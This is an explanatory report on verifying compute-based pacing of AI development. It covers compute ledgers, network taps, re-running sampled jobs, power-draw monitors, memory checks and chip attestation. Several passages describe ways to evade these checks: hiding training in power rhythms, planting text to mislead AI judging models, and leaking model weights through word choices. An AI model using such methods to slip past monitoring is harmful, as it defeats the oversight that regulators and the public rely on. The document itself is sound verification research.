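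| Use of compute | Before pacing | With pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Serving customers, with results later used in training | 2% | 1% |
| Classifiers that look for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Capabilities research and development | 64% | 19% |
| Other research and development | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The capabilities total, which includes customer use that feeds back into training, falls from 66 per cent to 20 per cent. The slowdown comes from moving chips to other work, and the company can earn money from many of those chips by serving more customers.

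The company would then publish its figures, perhaps every two weeks, along with its method, its chip conversion rates, an estimate of the error and any discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve. It would also describe a random sample of, say, 30 projects that it had classed as not advancing capabilities, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. If a tenth of the compute in that category were mislabelled, the sample would include at least one mislabelled project about 96 per cent of the time, but if only 2 per cent were mislabelled, the chance would fall to about 45 per cent. Someone would still have to recognise the mislabelled project from the company's description.

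Dean and Larsen want companies to report the figures in documents where false statements carry a penalty. They would start with the safety framework that SB 53 requires and move as soon as possible to financial disclosures or a dedicated regulation. They expect legal liability to make chief executives and boards check their staff's figures more carefully, but acknowledge that executives might still lie or that employees might conspire without the executives' knowledge.

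In the post accompanying the proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap on capabilities work from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion" (a burst of progress driven by AI that improves AI) by a year. They think a year would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover and want governments to use the time to prepare something more durable. They published quickly and say they are "not very confident in any given detail".

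A cap on the share of computing power used for capabilities work also lets the company's total grow. Mint's *Why was Claude Mythos really delayed?* reports that OpenAI told investors its computing capacity had tripled in a year, to 1.9 gigawatts in 2025. If the invented company tripled its million chips while cutting its capabilities share from 66 to 20 per cent, the number of chips on capabilities work would fall only from 660,000 to 600,000. At the old share it would have used 1.98 million, so the cap would slow the company relative to its plans but would not shrink its current research much.

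### Does nearly every pacing rule need these accounts?

Lifland argues that almost any rule for slowing AI depends on this kind of accounting, including rules that never mention compute. For example, a rule might require a safeguard, such as monitoring of AI agents, and forbid large training runs until a company has it. A company could follow the rule on the chips that auditors can see and break it on others. Auditors must confirm that the visible chips are doing what the company claims and that no other chips are in use.

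His example of a delay on internal use shows how much this can involve. Suppose a company must wait three months before its own researchers may use a new model. The auditor has to establish that no internal job runs the model. If customers can already use it, the auditor also has to check that none of them is using it for research that gets back to the company. The company might also get help from a rival's model, and the company's own inference records would not show this.

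He also argues that rules should slow research as well as training. If a government delays large training runs but lets experiments continue, companies will build up better algorithms that they have not yet used. Spies could steal these algorithms, and progress could jump when the government approves the next run. To prevent this build-up, a verifier has to track the compute used for experiments, most of which are far smaller than the runs a compute threshold would cover.

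Lifland rates his confidence as medium, and he makes an exception for rules as extreme as switching the chips off. A cap on how many chips a country may own is another exception, since it needs no record of what the chips are doing. Other rules need only a rough account of how compute is used. To enforce a ban on unapproved training, for example, an auditor must distinguish training from inference but not safety research from capabilities research. Sensors might help with this. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) detected hidden training from the electric current that a chip drew. The argument for counting all of a company's compute is therefore stronger than the argument for sorting all of it by purpose, which is necessary only for rules that treat some research differently from other research.

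### Chips missing from the books

An auditor who counts only the chips a company owns will miss any it rents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates the compute that five leading developers use separately from the compute they own, because some of them rent most of what they use. The rental market is large and disorganized. Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley* describes a broker, San Francisco Compute, whose staff search the world for spare capacity and once found AI servers in what looked like a converted chicken coop in rural America. Small clusters like that mostly serve start-ups, but a large developer could rent many of them through another company.

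There is plenty of compute to rent. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the leading developers together probably used less than half. Dean and Larsen consider work on outside compute one of the most worrying forms of evasion, partly because a company could do it without lying outright. They would require each company to state explicitly that it has done no such work.

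Documents written for investors offer one check on a company's total computing power. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts would run about 1.4 million H100-class chips. A company wants to show investors a large total, but a pacing rule would give it a reason to show an auditor a small one. If the auditor compared the two totals with each other and with rental contracts and electricity bills, the company would have less room to adjust either total.

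Compute can also go uncounted even when the inventory lists every chip. Idle chips make up 7 per cent of the invented company's ledger, equal to 70,000 H100s, and an auditor needs evidence that they are idle. Conversion rates can also be wrong. If a company counts 100,000 new chips as two H100s each when they do the work of two and a half, the ledger omits 50,000 H100-equivalents. No single rate is right for every job, because chips differ in memory and in the kinds of arithmetic they do best, so even honest engineers could disagree about which rate to use.

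### What a 6 per cent error would allow

Dean and Larsen do not think their basic method could verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to cheat. They argue that additional measures could hold the error to about 6 per cent even under that pressure. This figure is a projection, and its importance depends heavily on what it is a share of.

If the 6 per cent is a share of total compute, a company with a million H100s could misreport about 20 million of its 336 million chip-hours each fortnight, the equivalent of 60,000 chips running continuously. At 40 per cent utilisation, those chips could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about seven weeks. If the 6 per cent is instead a share of the capabilities compute that remains under pacing, which is a fifth of the total in the example, it equals only 12,000 chips, and the same run would take about eight months.

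Even accounts with the larger error, 6 per cent, would be useful for some purposes. A company that spent two-thirds of its compute on capabilities work while claiming to obey a 15 per cent cap would have to hide about half of its compute, and the accounts would easily expose that. They would be much weaker evidence that a company claiming to use 15 per cent was not using 21, and they could not rule out a single forbidden run of 10^26 FLOP.

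Honest mistakes would probably be scattered over thousands of jobs and would not add up to one secret project. A company that understood the audit could concentrate its false entries where the checks were weakest. But the project would have to go unnoticed in at least three successive disclosures, and the staff who worked on it would know about it.

### Judging what counts as capabilities research

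A meter can show how much computing a job took, and perhaps that the job was training, but somebody has to judge what it was for and what it is likely to lead to. For example, a team might train a model to notice mistakes in its own reasoning. This would make the model safer, because it would mislead people less often, and more capable, because it would get more research tasks right. The team would use the same chips, code and electricity whether its goal was safety or capability.

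Dean and Larsen deal with such cases by counting any work that improves capabilities as capabilities work, even if it also improves safety. They admit that a crisp definition is hard to give. *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) sets three tests for a definition. Restricting the activities it covers should substantially slow AI progress. The restriction should still do so when companies rename or rearrange their work to escape it. Reasonable experts should mostly agree on how the definition applies.

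They point out that a very simple definition, which counts everything an AI company does, would pass all three. They want a narrower one so that companies can use the rest of their compute for safety and the public keeps access to new models, which spreads both power and knowledge of what the models can do. They don't expect the boundary to be exact. In doubtful cases, they would rather count harmless work as capabilities research than leave out useful capabilities research, and they would ignore activities that take little compute.

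That preference could hold back some safety research. Under a 15 per cent cap, a safety project that an auditor classed as capabilities research would compete for chips with the company's most profitable experiments, and might lose. Westover and Sheffield suggest that if the definition is too hard to apply, regulators could drop the exemptions for narrow safety work and narrow product development. The rule would then be easier to check, but it would restrict some of the safety research that a slowdown is meant to allow time for.

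The number of jobs makes the judgement harder. Ghaffary reports in Bloomberg (*Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*) that more than 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time in August 2026. People could not read the records of so many agents unaided. Dean and Larsen propose using both AI and people to classify jobs. An auditor would then have to test the AI classifier, for instance by having people label a random sample of jobs without seeing its answers.

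In 2025 the UN Scientific Advisory Board listed the amount and allocation of compute among the things verifiers could check now or soon. This seems reasonable for the split between customers and internal work, where accounts and payments leave records, but it is optimistic for the split between kinds of research. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* says that a well-run system based on each company's level of risk would be ideal, but raises the concern that risk assessment is subjective and so gives a malicious or incompetent government too much discretion. Compute accounts only partly solve that problem. Officials would no longer have to judge how dangerous a whole model is, but they would still have to judge the purpose of many separate computing jobs.

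### What developers have disclosed

Anthropic published some figures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026). Its three measures are the allocation of compute, the share of research done by AI, and the oversight of AI agents. The company called compute "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

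News reports disagree about what the compute figures mean. Ghaffary writes that 6 to 12 per cent of Anthropic's computing resources went to safety monitoring, depending on the type of research. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that safety work took about 6 per cent of the compute for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July, and that the 12 per cent was research driven by AI. EconoTimes is more specific about the dates and what the percentages are shares of, but it is the less established outlet. If its account is right, the figures cannot go straight into a ledger like Dean and Larsen's. If research took 70 per cent of a company's compute, for example, 6 per cent of research compute would be about 4 per cent of the total. A single week may also be unrepresentative, particularly if a large training run starts or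 ends in it.

These are the company's own estimates. Anthropic has also said it will give independent evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk teams, and have them monitor measures such as these. That would provide the outside check that a disclosure needs, if the evaluators can see the underlying logs and remain independent of Anthropic.

In November, an assessment by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, showed how much of the evidence might stay private. METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. AP (2026) reported METR's finding that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most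 informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to protect information that could help other developers move faster.

Detailed compute accounts could raise the same concern, since rivals could learn from a list of a company's largest projects where it expects progress. Lifland considers public disclosure desirable but less necessary than the audit. An auditor could therefore see the full accounts while the public saw only the main percentages, but competitors deciding whether to slow down would then have to trust the auditor.

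## How can outsiders check what ran on chips they do not trust?

A company accounts for its compute using logs from machines it controls, so an auditor who doubts an entry needs a record that the company could not have rewritten. Verification is even harder between rival states, because the verifier distrusts the prover's chips and software, and the prover does not want a foreign computer near its model weights.

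Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a system for checking what ran on chips the verifier does not trust. Cankaya assumes that each side is a government working with all its companies and has some of the most skilled hackers in the world. He also assumes that the prover, the side being checked, wants to keep any cheating secret and will hold back if discovery is likely. The system therefore only needs to create a high risk that cheating is caught, rather than make every forbidden job impossible.

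Cankaya doubts that totals, such as the FLOP used for training or the share of chips doing inference, would be enough. Suppose a treaty allows only models that have passed agreed tests. A slightly altered copy of an approved model uses the same chips for the same time as the original, so the totals would be identical. His system therefore captures enough evidence to identify each job.

### Recording traffic without reading it

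The system treats a group of chips as a closed box. For inference, the box can be a pod of a few hundred chips. The chips exchange huge amounts of data with each other, but users' requests and the model's answers pass over a much slower link to the outside. A network tap on that link copies everything that crosses it. Banks, telephone companies and armed forces already use these taps. Deutsche Börse used 60 to capture and timestamp trading traffic in Frankfurt.

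Evidence of a user's request then builds up in four steps.

1. The request enters the pod and the answer leaves it. The tap copies both, along with everything else on the line, such as file transfers and maintenance commands.
2. The tap converts each batch of data into a hash, a short digital fingerprint. Changing a single character of the data would change the hash, but the hash does not reveal the data.
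3. The hash leaves over an optical fibre, and a splitter gives one copy to the verifier and one to the prover. The prover computes the same hash from its own copy of the traffic, which confirms that the tap sent nothing else.
4. The prover keeps the original data, or the means to reproduce it, and writes a manifest stating which hashes belong to which jobs.

The hash serves as a commitment. The verifier holds it from the moment the job runs, so the prover cannot later replace a forbidden job with a harmless one. The verifier cannot tell from the hash what users asked or what the model answered.

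Training is harder to enclose. The box might have to contain the whole cluster, or the verifier would need taps on the much faster links between the chips. The engineering firm Amodo is studying whether optical splitters work reliably at those speeds.

### Re-running a sample in a sealed facility

At any later time, the verifier can pick hashes at random and challenge the prover to produce the data they were computed from. The challenge travels over a one-way link into a sealed facility on the prover's site. The prover supplies the data and whatever else is needed to repeat the jobs, including the model's weights.

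Cankaya wants at least three independently built computers in the facility, one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party. Each computer receives the same data and confirms that the data match the commitment. It then re-runs the job, compares the output with the recorded one, and checks whether the job followed the treaty's rules, for instance whether the model is on the approved list or whether the user was asking for forbidden help. An answer leaves the facility only if all the computers agree. The prover and verifier settle the answer's form in advance. If everything is in order, the answer might list only the hashes that the verifier asked about.

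A prover that cannot produce matching data fails the challenge outright. If the data match but the re-run gives a different output, the prover may have described the job falsely or there may have been a technical fault, so the two sides must investigate. If the computers give different answers, no answer is released and the two sides must also investigate.

Separating capture from evaluation lets engineers design each for its own job. A tap runs constantly beside all of the prover's secrets, so it should be too simple to hack. Cankaya proposes fixed circuits that can compute hashes but cannot be reprogrammed. Evaluation, such as judging whether a conversation helped someone build a weapon, takes complicated software that experts will want to change. That software can run in a facility of perhaps three server racks, which guards can watch much more closely than a whole data centre. The verifier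 can also recheck old records with better software, so a prover that fools today's checks could still be caught later.

The judging software would probably include AI models, because millions of records are too many for people to read. A prover could plant text in the records to mislead those models. Cankaya lists how well the models can resist this as an open research question.

### Avoiding the need for shared chips

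In theory, both sides could use a chip they had inspected together. Cankaya advises against this because there is no accepted way to prove that a complex chip contains no hidden functions. Researchers have sabotaged chips by changing only the chemical treatment of the silicon, which leaves the circuit looking normal even under an electron microscope. Specialists in nuclear arms control spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple circuits.

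In his design, each side trusts only its own processors, and the shared parts contain none. An optical splitter gives both sides the same signal, so each can check what the other's machine sends. The simplest splitter is a pair of glass fibres fused together, which an inspector can examine under a microscope.

The verifier's device could still hide information in the timing or brightness of its light pulses. To prevent this, the prover converts the light into an electrical signal and back again, then sends it on at times the prover chooses. Another splitter returns a copy to the verifier's device, which confirms that the prover passed the message on unchanged. A rigged device could still leak one bit of information with each deliberate fault, so the two sides would agree on how many faults to tolerate.

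Re-running a large model also takes fast AI chips, which possibly neither side can trust. Cankaya proposes having a small trusted computer send such a chip the job's inputs but not the output that the prover reported. The trusted computer then compares the chip's output with the reported one. A compromised chip has no answer to copy, so it can pass only by doing the computation correctly.

All of this depends on there being no hidden channels into or out of the box. If the prover can move data by radio or over the power lines, for example, a hidden job may leave no commitment for the verifier to challenge. Cankaya proposes guards, shielding, filters and jamming, and considers it realistic to hold hidden channels below kilobits per second, though not to eliminate them. This defence is much stronger against removing a trained model than against secretly using one. At one kilobit per second,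 moving a one-terabyte model out of the building would take about 250 years, but sending out a 600-token answer would take about 20 seconds.

Nobody has built the whole system yet. Cankaya calls the paper a working draft and asks experts to find its mistakes. He wants a version that engineers could add to existing data centres within weeks or months, for less than 10 per cent, and ideally less than 1 per cent, of the cost of the monitored hardware. He does not know how much of a data centre's ordinary traffic a prover could fully explain, and the rest could hide something.

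### How many jobs must the verifier check?

The verifier needs to re-run only a small sample. If a share f of the recorded jobs breaks the rule and the verifier checks n of them at random, the chance of catching at least one is:

1 − (1 − f)^n

With f at 0.1 per cent and n at 3,000, the chance is 1 − 0.999^3,000, or about 95 per cent.

| Jobs checked | Chance of a catch if 1% break the rule | Chance of a catch if 0.1% break the rule |
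|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | More than 99.9% | 63% |
| 3,000 | More than 99.9% | 95% |
| 10,000 | More than 99.9% | More than 99.9% |

The formula does not include the total number of jobs. Cankaya's example is a fleet of 200,000 chips that handles about 17 billion requests a day. Re-running 3,000 of those requests, fewer than one in five million, would probably expose a prover that misused one request in a thousand. If all requests took equal work, that misuse would occupy about 200 chips, far fewer than the thousands that Baker and colleagues count as large-scale.

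The formula holds only if the check detects every forbidden job it examines. If it detected only half of them, the 95 per cent would fall to 78. The formula also covers only jobs that passed the tap, and counts them all equally. A training run listed in the manifest as one job among billions would almost never be sampled, so the verifier has to sample small pieces of work, such as single training steps.

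False alarms are the other difficulty. If a technical fault causes one honest job in 1,000 not to match, a verifier that checks 3,000 jobs a day will find about three mismatches even when nobody is cheating. A prover that broke the rule in 0.1 per cent of its jobs would produce about six. By chance, an honest prover would produce six or more on about 8 per cent of days, and the cheating one three or fewer on about 15 per cent, so one day's count cannot reliably distinguish them. After ten days the expected totals would be 30 and 60, which are much easier to tell apart, but only if both sides already agree on the normal fault rate.

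Even a clear excess of mismatches would not show which ones were deliberate. Cankaya calls this the attribution problem. If the prover can blame every failure on a bug, the risk of detection deters much less, but if the verifier treats every bug as a violation, the agreement will soon collapse. He cites the overconfident claims about Iraq's weapons as a warning against escalating on ambiguous evidence. He recommends testing the system beforehand to learn which faults are common, and agreeing on a series of increasingly intrusive investigations that ends with a finding of either error or malice. He does not specify what those investigations would involve, partly because that is a political question.

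### When honest re-runs give different answers

AI chips produce many innocent mismatches because they round as they add long lists of numbers, so the order of the additions affects the result. Suppose a chip keeps only three digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total of 100.8 rounds to 101. The order depends on the type of chip, the software and the batch size (the number of requests the chip processes together).

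These tiny differences can change a model's choice of word, and the rest of the answer may then change too. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a large model produced 80 different answers to the same prompt over 1,000 runs, even though it always chose its most likely next token.

Karvonen and colleagues developed a way to tell rounding from real changes. A model gives each possible next token a score. The software then usually adds a random number to each score and picks the token with the highest total. If the verifier has the seed, the starting number from which the software generates its random numbers, it can add exactly the same ones. It then runs the model over the prompt and the reported answer together, which is typically three to five times faster than generating the answer again. At each position it calculates:

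gap = total for the verifier's preferred token − total for the prover's reported token

The gap is zero when the tokens agree, which happened for more than 98 per cent of tokens. A small gap suggests rounding, while a large one suggests a different model, different settings or an altered answer. The verifier averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with the average for honest runs.

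The researchers tested this on three open models, the largest with 30 billion weights, using about a million tokens for each set-up. One simulated cheat stored each weight in 4 bits instead of 16, which makes a model cheaper to run. The method distinguished this model's answers from those of the 16-bit version almost perfectly within 300 tokens. It typically needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect a subtler change, which stored the model's intermediate calculations from earlier in the conversation at lower precision.

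In a more sensitive version, the prover also records a compressed fingerprint of the model's internal values. Two tokens were then enough to detect the 4-bit weights. But a prover could make a valid fingerprint by running the right model over text from anywhere. The fingerprint therefore shows only that the model processed the text, and the token check is still needed to test whether the model wrote it.

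The basic version of the method could not reliably detect a slight increase in randomness or a rare simulated fault when honest runs of the largest model came from a mix of chip types. It could detect them when the verifier used the same hardware and software as the prover. The researchers excluded one honest software package from their main comparison because its answers differed as much as those from one of the simulated cheats. A treaty would therefore have to define which differences still count as the same computation. The researchers did not test speculative decoding, a common way to speed up inference in which a small model drafts text for a larger one to check.

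A prover could also use the remaining variation to hide messages in a model's choice of words. For example, a hacked server could leak a model's weights piece by piece inside normal-looking answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) uses re-running to limit how much information can leak this way, though this method cannot rule out leaks entirely.

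Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, tries to remove the variation altogether. He argues that the differences are mostly not random and that a verifier can reproduce a result bit for bit if the prover records five things: the chip model, the exact weights, how the model was divided among chips, the software versions and the batch size. Only the batch size changes while the model runs, and logging it takes one number per step. In his tests, repeated runs under the same conditions gave identical results on different physical chips, except for some compressed models whose software let parts of the chip add numbers in whatever order they finished.

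Cankaya also wrote a program that imitates the rounding of several Nvidia chips on an ordinary processor. In one test on part of a small model, it matched all 71 million intermediate values exactly. He estimates that checking 3,200 typical requests a day would take about three server processors for the arithmetic alone, and at least ten times as many once the extra work of imitating the chips is included. That is still very few compared with a fleet of 200,000 AI chips.

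If this works on frontier systems, a prover could no longer explain a mismatch as ordinary rounding. Rounding would also help the verifier, because an unreported software change or extra requests slipped into a batch could alter the last digits. But Cankaya tested only Nvidia chips, and his program does not yet cover "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only part of their weights for each token. He says most frontier models are of this type. The results come from a single researcher whose larger design depends on them, though he has published the code for others to check.

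Checks that require less computation generally prove less. *TensorCommitments* (2026) reports a method that adds under 1 per cent to the prover's running time for a model with 13 billion weights and does not require the verifier to have an AI chip, but it does not prove that the whole computation was correct. Zero-knowledge proofs could prove that without revealing the weights, but they require far more computation.

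### Re-running part of a training run

An inference job takes seconds, but a frontier training run can occupy thousands of chips for months, and repeating all of it would take as much computation as the original. Proof-of-learning, which Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021, lets a verifier repeat only parts of the run. The developer saves the weights at regular points, called checkpoints, and records the data and settings used between them. The verifier picks some of the stages between checkpoints, repeats the training from the saved weights, and checks whether the resulting weights are close enough to those saved at the next checkpoint.

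Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) adapted the idea to international agreements. In his proposal, chips would occasionally store a fingerprint of the weights in their memory. Inspectors would examine a sample of chips, and the developer would have to produce a training record that accounted for the fingerprints they found. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) then looked at how to verify the data. A model briefly does unusually well on examples it has just seen, so a verifier can test a checkpoint for signs that the developer used the declared data at that stage.

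Sampling works well if a false record affects much of the run. Suppose a developer divides a run into 1,000 equal stages and a verifier repeats 20 of them at random, using 2 per cent of the original computation. If a tenth of the stages are false, the verifier has an 88 per cent chance of catching at least one. If only one is false, the chance is 2 per cent. But even a short burst of training near the end can change what a model will do, so a verifier might always repeat the last stages as well as a random sample.

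Exact repetition is also less certain for training than for inference. Cankaya did not test it for training, and he notes that some training software adds numbers in an unpredictable order. Other software uses a fixed order, and he says frontier developers already prefer it because it makes training more stable and easier to reproduce. If that is right, a treaty could require it with little extra burden on developers.

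Even a perfect proof of one training run does not show that there were no others. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) point out in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that these protocols depend on the prover's cooperation. To find undeclared work, the verifier needs evidence that the prover did not supply.

### Listening to the power supply

This evidence can come from sensors outside the chip, such as a meter on the power cable, a microphone or a heat camera. The verifier owns the sensors, and the prover's software cannot alter their readings. Engineers could also add them to existing data centres without waiting for new chips.

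Kimpson, Baker and Graham asked how much hidden computing could go undetected even with a perfect power meter. Every operation uses energy, but the amount varies with the type of arithmetic, the numbers involved and the chip's voltage, all of which the prover controls. Suppose a declared job could plausibly use anywhere from 80 to 120 kilowatt-hours. A prover that completes it with 80 can use another 40 for hidden work without exceeding that range. If the hidden work needs half as much energy per operation as the declared job, those 40 kilowatt-hours could be enough for as much computing as the whole declared job, provided the chips have time for it.

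Power readings alone are a poor measure of how much computing took place. In measurements on Nvidia A100 chips, the limit on hidden work was 116 per cent of the machine's capacity in the worst case, where every condition favours the cheat at once. The figure can exceed 100 per cent because it is relative to capacity in the declared type of arithmetic, and hidden work may use a faster type. A schedule designed to keep the energy total unchanged hid at least 41 per cent.

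The limit fell to 5.9 per cent when the verifier could also re-run the declared work under known conditions and the prover accepted the tightest restrictions. For a company with a million chips, that would still be equivalent to 59,000 chips. But the improvement shows how much more effective a meter is when combined with re-running.

A meter is better for identifying the type of work being done. In large training runs, thousands of chips calculate, exchange results and start again together, so a data centre's total power use rises and falls in a rhythm. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), the same three researchers looked for this rhythm in simulated power readings taken at least twice a second. They detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent.

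They also tried eight ways to hide the training. Only extreme variation in the amount of work per step succeeded. In its strongest form, this hid the training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute observations, but over a whole day the detection method still caught at least 87 per cent of such runs. In small-scale training, the disguise also required 93 to 267 per cent more compute for the same result. These figures are promising, but the cooling systems, other customers and faults in a real data centre may not behave like the simulation.

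Kimpson tested a similar idea on real hardware. He clamped a sensor around a power cable of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded the current for 23.4 hours. He recorded the permitted work, which was inference and idling, and had software flag anything that looked different, rather than teaching it to recognise training. The software caught all 188 episodes of training he had hidden among declared inference on the test day, with a typical delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

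One false alarm is too few to estimate the rate reliably. But if 20,000 chips each had such a sensor and the rate held, the verifier would get about 2,300 false alarms an hour. It would then have to combine readings from many chips or use alarms only to choose which jobs to re-run. Even a correct alarm shows only that the chip did something undeclared, which might be a harmless calculation or an honest mistake.

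Kimpson also found that the monitor can fail unnoticed. If some training takes place while the verifier is recording the permitted work, the monitor learns to treat training as normal. Even a small amount can stop it from detecting some kinds of hidden training, and it then raises no alarms, just as it would if the prover were honest. The verifier therefore has to supervise the recording and later test the monitor with training that closely resembles what a cheating prover might run.

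The experiment used one chip and a model with 168 million weights, far smaller than a frontier model, and the simulated cheat did not adapt to the monitor. Adaptation could matter a great deal. Kimpson reports that in two earlier studies, software that had learned from examples of both permitted and forbidden work recognised model training with 97 and 98 per cent accuracy. Against some disguises the software had not seen before, the detection rate fell below 50 per cent.

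### Checking that memory is empty

A verifier may also want to check that a machine is not holding a forbidden model. It can fill the machine's memory with random data, leaving no room for anything else, and then request pieces of the data from unpredictable positions. The data must be truly random, because the prover could compress or regenerate anything with a pattern. If the prover secretly kept a tenth of the memory for itself, each request would have a one-in-ten chance of hitting a missing piece, and 50 requests would expose the gap more than 99 per cent of the time.

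The prover might instead store the missing pieces on another machine and fetch them when asked. The verifier can detect this by timing the answers. According to Cankaya, a chip's server can read its own working memory in about 100 nanoseconds but takes 10 to 20 times as long to fetch data from a neighbouring server. The verifier's timer would have to be very close to the server to measure the difference. As far as Cankaya knows, nobody has shown that such a timer can distinguish one server's memory from another's over a network. The verifier could also disconnect the machine from its neighbours during the test.

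He estimates that filling the working memory of a whole pod would take tens of minutes, and filling its disks would take hours. The chips cannot do normal work during the check, so it suits occasional events, such as the start of an agreement, better than constant monitoring. Amodo has run initial experiments with it.

A related test measures whether a chip has spare capacity. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) describes giving the chip puzzles made of large matrix multiplications, the operation that makes up most AI work. A chip also running a hidden job should answer more slowly.

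The challenger can check the answers with far less computation than the chip needs to produce them. To test whether matrix A times matrix B equals C, it picks a random list of numbers, r, and compares A × (B × r) with C × r. For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, the chip does about a trillion multiplications, while each check takes about 300 million. If r consists of random zeros and ones, a wrong answer fails the check at least half the time, so 20 repeats leave less than a one-in-a-million chance of missing it. The check confirms that the answer is right, but not which chip computed it. The prover might pass the puzzle to another machine, so the test also depends on precise timing or on cutting the chip off from others.

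### The first pilots

Two organisations are combining these methods on real hardware, as they describe in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Amodo is building a system that uses network taps and DiFR on a rack of H200 chips, so that a verifier can record traffic and later re-run some of it. It is also working on hashing network data, power analysis, tap design and memory erasure. Kimpson used an H200 chip on equipment that Amodo provides to researchers, but he does not say it was part of this rack.

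The start-up Lucid Computing runs a testbed of H100 servers inside a research cluster. A government-funded red team, whose task is to defeat the checks, has technical authority over the test plan and publishes the results, including negative ones. This is valuable because in the experiments by Karvonen and colleagues and by Kimpson, the researchers who designed the check also chose the cheats to test it against. An independent team has no reason to go easy on the method and can change its approach when an attack fails.

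The description of both pilots comes from the people running them and gives no results. A successful pilot on one rack would show that the taps can keep up with real traffic and that honest re-runs match often enough to be useful. It would not test the harder case of training across thousands of chips. A red team with a government grant also has far fewer resources than a state that wants to protect a secret programme.

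## What can chips and cryptographic proofs attest to?

Many chips can already produce a signed statement of which software they are running, a process called remote attestation. A verifier who relies on this statement has to trust the chip and the company that made it. Network taps and re-runs don't require trust in the chip, because they gather evidence from outside it. A verifier can also check a cryptographic proof without trusting the machine that produced it, but producing the proof takes far more computing than attestation.

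### How a chip attests to its software

Attestation, like a location check, relies on the chip's private key. Anyone can check the chip's signatures with the matching public key. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, a paper by Google, OpenMined and others, explain how this works in cloud data centres. With the usual start-up check added, the steps are:

1. The maker burns secret numbers into the chip at the factory. The chip derives its private key from them, and the maker publishes a certificate vouching for the matching public key.
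2. When the machine starts, it loads its software in layers, from the firmware that controls the hardware up to the operating system and the application. Under secure boot, the machine refuses to load a layer without an approved signature.
3. Each layer computes a hash of the next one before starting it. In a common scheme, the chip updates a running value, called the measurement, by the rule: new measurement = hash(old measurement, hash of next layer). Changing any layer therefore changes the final measurement.
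4. The verifier sends a random number. The chip signs a report that contains this number, the measurement and a temporary public key. The random number shows that the report is new. The temporary key lets the verifier send data that only this software on this chip can read.
5. The verifier checks the chip's signature and the maker's certificate, then compares the measurement with the value it expects. If they match, the verifier can send its data.

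The expected value should come from source code that anyone can read. If the software has a reproducible build, everyone who compiles that source gets the same file and so the same measurement. Without a reproducible build, the verifier would know that the software had not changed, but not what the software was. A verifier can leave the rebuilding to others, because a single honest person who gets a different value can expose a substitution.

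Attestation is most useful when the chip also keeps the program's data secret from the machine's owner. A trusted execution environment, or enclave, does this by encrypting the program's memory. The chip creates a new key each time the enclave starts and destroys it when the enclave stops, so an owner who removed the memory would find only scrambled data. A company can then send secrets to someone else's computer, knowing which program will handle them.

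### What a valid report leaves open

A valid report shows that certain software was running on a genuine chip when the verifier asked, but not that the software does what a rule requires. Suppose the attested program counts the operations in each training run and stops the run at a legal limit. If a bug resets the count whenever a run restarts, a developer could train far past the limit while every report remained valid. Somebody has to check the code for such faults. Trask and colleagues give the example of an enclave that still allows remote logins, which would let an administrator change the program after the chip had attested to it.

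The report also covers only the chip that produced it. A prover could attest to a permitted job on one chip while training a forbidden model on the next, so the verifier still needs to know how many chips there are and get a report from each one. Enclaves can even make verification harder, because the encryption that hides a customer's data from the data centre's owner would also hide a forbidden job from an inspector. A rule that jobs must run inside enclaves would help only if it also restricted those jobs to software the verifier had examined.

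Finally, the verifier has to trust the chip's maker. The lowest layers of software are the maker's own secret code, which outsiders cannot rebuild. Trask and colleagues accept this because every report depends on the maker's key anyway. They add that the code is the same for every customer, so a data centre operator cannot alter it to attack one of them, and that a verifier can reject old versions with known flaws. But if the maker's certification key leaked, or the maker certified a false key, someone could imitate a genuine chip and sign any report they liked. An enclave's security therefore assumes that its maker and its operator will not collude, which is reasonable for a hospital renting a server but much less so for a state checking a rival.

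### Attestation in commercial products

Nvidia sells enclaves as "confidential computing". The H100 supports them, although Fleet Intelligence cannot obtain a signed statement from it. The H100 works with a general-purpose processor from AMD or Intel that has its own enclave, and the verifier checks reports from both. Trask and colleagues put the loss of speed at under 5 per cent, a figure they took from a 2023 Nvidia article and did not measure themselves.

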